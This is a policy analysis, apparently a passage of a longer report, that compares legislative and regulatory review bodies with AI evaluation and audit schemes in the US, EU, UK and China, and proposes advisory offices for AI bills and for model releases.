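| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Commission department with a draft impact assessment | The draft assessment | About four weeks | Commission does both |
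| French Conseil d'État | Government, for every bill | The draft bill | About three weeks | State pays; most members are career judges |
| French Conseil constitutionnel | Opposition deputies | The adopted law | One month | State pays; politicians appoint |
| California working group | Governor | Published evidence and comments | Almost nine months | Governor chose the leaders |
| Australian Productivity Commission | Treasurer | Submissions and public data | Several months | Government does both |
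| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | Committee chair, board or director | Agency information, by right | Often 18 months or more | Congress paid; a bipartisan board appointed the director |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Committee that approves a bill | The bill and government data | No fixed time | Congress does both |
| US Senate parliamentarian | Senators who dispute a provision | The text and senators' arguments | Days or weeks | Senate does both |
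| Apollo Research and METR | Developer | What the contract allows | Days to months | Developer or charities pay; developer chooses the evaluator |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Institute and developer, by agreement | Early models, sometimes details of safeguards | What the launch schedule allows | Government does both |
| US interventions of June 2026 | Officials | Amazon's report; OpenAI's preview | No fixed time | Government does both |
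| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Company, which must apply | Test accounts and the company's own tests | Often months | State does both |
| EU AI Office and Code of Practice | Developer before release, AI Office afterwards | AI Office can demand documents and test models | No compulsory wait | Developer hires evaluators; Commission funds the Office |
| FDA advisory committees | FDA | Trial results and the staff's assessment | A short meeting, after advance reading | FDA does both |

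| Case | Publication | Consequence of an adverse finding | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny Board | After the Commission adopts the proposal | Revision and resubmission, with exceptions since April 2026 | Officials rewrote the AI Act's assessment; little evidence that the Act changed |
| Conseil d'État | Its opinion on the bill was public | None | The bill adopted most of its recommendations |
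| Conseil constitutionnel | Reasoned decision | The clause falls or gets a binding interpretation | One article struck out, one "may" read as "must" |
| California working group | Draft and final reports | None | Probably some details of SB 53 |
| Productivity Commission | Interim report | None | Government dropped the guardrails, perhaps for other reasons |
| OTA | Reports | None | Probably helped bring a vaccine into Medicare |
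| CBO | Estimates | Budget procedures that Congress can set aside | Committees fit measures to their targets |
| Senate parliamentarian | Senators announce the advice | Provision normally needs 60 votes | The ban on state AI laws became a funding condition |
| Apollo and METR | Usually needs the developer's consent | None | Anthropic retrained Claude Opus 4, perhaps entirely for its own reasons |
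| UK AISI and CAISI | Selective in the UK, little now in the US | None | Companies repaired safeguards |
| US interventions | Mostly private letters | Withdrawal or delay | Fable 5 was offline for 18 days; GPT-5.6 came 13 days later |
| CAC | Approvals only | The service cannot launch | Companies adjust models until they pass |
| EU AI Office and Code | Developer reports to the Office | Fines, restrictions or recall | No order publicly known by early December |
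| FDA committees | Votes and most discussions | None | FDA approved 97 per cent of new drugs after a positive vote and 33 per cent after a negative one |

Most of these cases differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to credit a result to one feature. For example, the Chinese regulator probably changes more models than UK AISI does, but it can also keep a service off the market, it tests for different things, and it deals with companies that were already censoring their products. Better evidence comes from cases where two bodies reviewed the same text, or one body worked under two sets of rules.

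### Early or late

The French surveillance article is the best evidence that reviewers change more when they are consulted early. The Conseil d'État got most of what it asked for. Five months later, the Conseil constitutionnel changed the effect of one word, partly because it could only consider whether the article was constitutional.

Early reviewers also miss more. The Scrutiny Board never examined the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the California group finished before legislators removed the audits from SB 53, and Apollo tested a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic did not release. Repeated review helps, but it takes time that developers may not allow. UK AISI did four rounds of review with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and still had not tested the final safeguards when the product launched.

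### Standing or temporary

These cases can't show whether standing bodies have more influence than temporary ones. The Productivity Commission is permanent and the California group was not, but they also answered different questions for politicians who wanted different things. The FDA allows a better comparison because permanent and temporary committee members vote on the same drug at the same meeting. Both kinds of member agreed with the agency at similar rates, but they all served on standing committees, so the comparison is only about individual members.

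Members of a temporary group can return to their subject, as a permanent body can, but they no longer have an official role. In November 2026, two contributors to the California report, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-wrote a sequel, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), on how to implement SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment published the sequel, which no governor had requested.

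### Public or confidential

UK AISI and CAISI reported flaws to companies in private, and the companies fixed many of them. Public advice often had an effect when other people used it in their own arguments. French deputies quoted the Conseil d'État to the judges, and Californian business groups cited the working group's report against a bill whose supporters said the report had inspired it.

These results do not show that private advice works better, because the known cases probably make confidential testing look more successful than it is. The public hears about confidential tests mostly when a company or institute chooses to describe them, and a company has little reason to describe a warning it ignored.

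Keeping findings secret and keeping rules secret also require separate justifications. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the rules of its review.

### Replies and resubmissions

A duty to reply to advice did not decide the outcome of any of these cases, so it is still unclear how well a compulsory reply would work. OpenAI voluntarily explained which recommendations on gpt-oss it had rejected, and the French parliament refused to attach any consequence to ignoring the CNIL's opinion.

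There is more evidence about stronger procedural consequences, which seem to make people change a text in advance. Senator Cruz redrafted the ban on state AI laws before the parliamentarian gave her advice. Congressional committees draft bills with CBO's figures in mind, and the officials who wrote the AI Act's impact assessment promised revisions before the Scrutiny Board had graded it. The Board also found a gap in quality between impact assessments and evaluations in 2023, which is weak evidence for the same effect.

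### Who sets the standard, who tests and who decides

An AI developer often writes its own safety policy, tests its model against the policy and decides whether to release it. In drug approval, the company, the FDA and the FDA's advisers divide these tasks.

The US executive order of June 2026 has the director of the NSA both set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside able to catch mistakes.

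Liu wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark and how the government applies it. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They also have secure facilities and have worked with the agencies before. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services that outside assessors have examined. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

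The main weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the organisations checking the NSA's work. Like the Scrutiny Board, these organisations might judge independently while remaining part of the system they review. They would probably be better at finding a faulty test question than at challenging a threshold that suited senior officials. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money. The benchmark would need checking only when it changed, but an assessor between each developer and the agencies could delay every model.

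### Audit schemes now under construction

Several American laws and bills try to create a profession of AI auditors. The table below draws on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) for two new California laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for SB 315, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the main federal bill.

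| Scheme | Who accredits the auditor | Who pays | When the audit happens | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency designates verifiers, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The assessed company may | When a company wants one | None required |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the same agency from 1 January 2029 | The audited company may; auditors pay a fee to register | When a company orders one | None |
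| California SB 53 | Nobody | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer must choose someone competent | The developer | Every year from 2028 | Indirect, through penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce Department licenses those who assess the largest developers | The developer may pay its compliance auditor | Compliance audit every year | Government could suspend a model in an emergency |
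| White House accord | Nobody | The company | External auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None required |

Newsom signed both of the new Californian laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" but states that no developer has to use one. It therefore only partly carries out one of the working group's main recommendations, although *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as carrying out that recommendation. A developer may still want to use a verifier, since a court can take an audit into account if someone sues over harm the model caused.

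According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards" for assessing AI systems. The final law instead has an existing agency write criteria for the verifiers, who propose their own methods. Choosing their own methods lets verifiers keep up with the technology, but two verifiers could examine the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions.

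AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It bars auditors from reviewing systems they helped build and requires them to list anything they could not examine. But the auditor delivers the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Legislators also weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version banned auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. These limits matter because the field has so few experts. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California working group, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on *Trust but Verify* has joined OpenAI.

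That report lists decisions California still has to make about SB 53, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its evaluators. SB 813 may eventually help with this, but SB 53 will have been in force for two years by the deadline for the verifiers' criteria.

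### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It was the first state to require independent audits, which will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. These rights are much stronger than those METR or Apollo usually get, although the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

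The audit checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass. Since the audit is annual, a developer may also release and replace models between reports. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 less than four months apart.

The audit could still affect a release indirectly. A framework has to describe how the developer reviews risks before deploying a model. If the developer ignored that process, the auditor would have to report it, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of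 annual revenue, and many developers would lose more than that by postponing a major launch.

The Illinois law does require one thing of developers in advance. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement mostly identifies the company and its owners, so this requirement is closer to registering a business than to approving a model.

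Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The compulsory audits in Illinois begin in 2028, and developers may have to hire auditors a year before California's registry opens.

### Audits in federal bills

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft released in June, would have required audits every six months by CAISI-certified verifiers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The new bill has an under secretary in the Commerce Department license verifiers, and it requires two kinds of check.

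Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Licensed verifiers would also assess whether very large developers take adequate precautions. The bill defines very large developers as those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Their precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and size. This test is more useful than checking whether a company followed its own rules, but it is much harder to apply. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic.

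The bill also gives verifiers an unusual reason to be strict. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. This may offset the temptation to please a client. It could also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every precaution they can think of, making it harder for developers to see which ones matter.

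According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. As the bill stands, the emergency power would not apply if a verifier reported a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency.

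The under secretary could easily exempt companies that pose little danger by raising the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower the thresholds. If developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those developers.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. If this Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The other sponsor's office said that the federal package would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so its passage could end the Illinois experiment before the first audit.

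The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act requires testing by the Energy Department instead of an audit. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a minimum penalty of $1 million a day for developers that refuse to take part or that deploy a model without complying. A developer that ignored the Act for a month would owe at least $30 million, ten times the maximum penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois.

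### The White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary, one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and the auditor.

CNA (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

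The companies will meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. They will also hire the auditors and decide what to do about the findings. The board committee is the accord's main safeguard against this control, but its members still owe their duties to the company. None of the published commitments requires a company to stop a release after a bad audit.

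### An advisory office for bills

One could build an advisory office for AI legislation entirely from existing features. The table gives one possible design and the drawback of each choice.

| Choice | Where it comes from | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent office of the legislature, with a board split evenly between the parties | OTA | Money every year, and no protection if the legislature stops paying |
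| The government must submit each AI bill before introducing it, and gets an opinion in three weeks | Conseil d'État | A short delay, and no time for original research |
| If the evidence is poor, officials must revise and resubmit it once | Scrutiny Board | Several months, perhaps spent improving the document and not the bill |
| The director can start a review of any bill or amendment | OTA | Less time for requests from members, who may then see less reason to fund the office |
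| The office publishes each opinion before the vote | FDA committees | Officials may be less frank, and the office may make political enemies |
| The office later checks its forecasts | OTA | Staff time, and some embarrassment |

A bill with good evidence would be delayed by three weeks. If the office rejected the evidence, and both sides then worked at the speed of the AI Act's review, officials would need about ten weeks to revise it and the office about four to review it again, making 17 weeks in total. After that, the government could introduce the bill whatever the office thought.

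The director's power to start a review matters because AI provisions can appear in bills on other subjects. The French surveillance article was part of an Olympics law, and the American ban on state AI laws was part of a budget bill. An office that waited for bills labelled as AI legislation might have missed both. The office also needs this power to review amendments, although it might then have only a day or two to write an opinion.

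The office's cost would depend on how much original research it did. The team proposed in the Tech FUTURES Act would cost $13.4 million a year, while one estimate for a modern OTA is nearly $100 million. The smaller sum might pay for legal and technical advice on AI bills, but probably not for many studies like the one on vaccines, which took OTA about 17 months.

In Congress, where members introduce the bills, the compulsory opinion would have to come after a committee approved a bill, as CBO's estimates do. By then the sponsors would usually have made public commitments that were hard to abandon.

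### An advisory office for models

An equivalent office for models could work like this:

1. The developer must give the office access to the final model and its safeguards 30 days before release.
2. The office reports flaws privately as it finds them, and tests the repairs.
3. Before release, the developer publishes a list of the recommendations it has adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.
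4. The office publishes its findings on the day of the release. The developer can ask it to remove secrets, but not unfavourable conclusions.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model.

Compulsory access comes from China, the 30 days from the US executive order, the private reports from UK AISI, the list from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and the publication rule from Apollo's pilot with OpenAI. The combination might work less well than its parts did, because no existing body combines them and the list, which was voluntary for OpenAI, would become compulsory.

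With compulsory access, as with a statutory right for UK AISI, companies might launch elsewhere first or volunteer less information. A developer that launched four models a year, one at a time, would also spend about 120 days waiting, at 30 days per model. If the developer changed a model during the review, the office would have to test it again or accept that its report described a different version, as Apollo's did.

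Public funding would mean the office didn't need developers' fees, but it would cost taxpayers a considerable amount. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At that rate, 20 reviews a year would cost $8 million in computing alone. The office could spend less by testing fewer models or testing them less thoroughly, but it would miss more flaws.

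A separate public body could write the testing standards, as happens in China. This would stop the office from lowering the standard for a company officials favoured or raising it for one they disliked. But standards take time to revise, and the developers who know enough to help write them would have an interest in making them easy to meet.

Guaranteed publication would give the office much of its influence. In the earlier example, a developer ignored advice when the chance of public criticism was 0.2, the cost of criticism was 20 and the cost of making the change was 10. If publication raised the chance to 0.9, the expected cost of criticism would be 18, and the developer would make the change even if it expected no government intervention. The cost of criticism might fall, though, if reports appeared every month and most listed some fault.

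The office could not stop a developer from releasing a model if the developer was willing to accept the criticism. If the developer published the model's weights, the office's warning would come out the same day, too late for any regulator to recall every copy.
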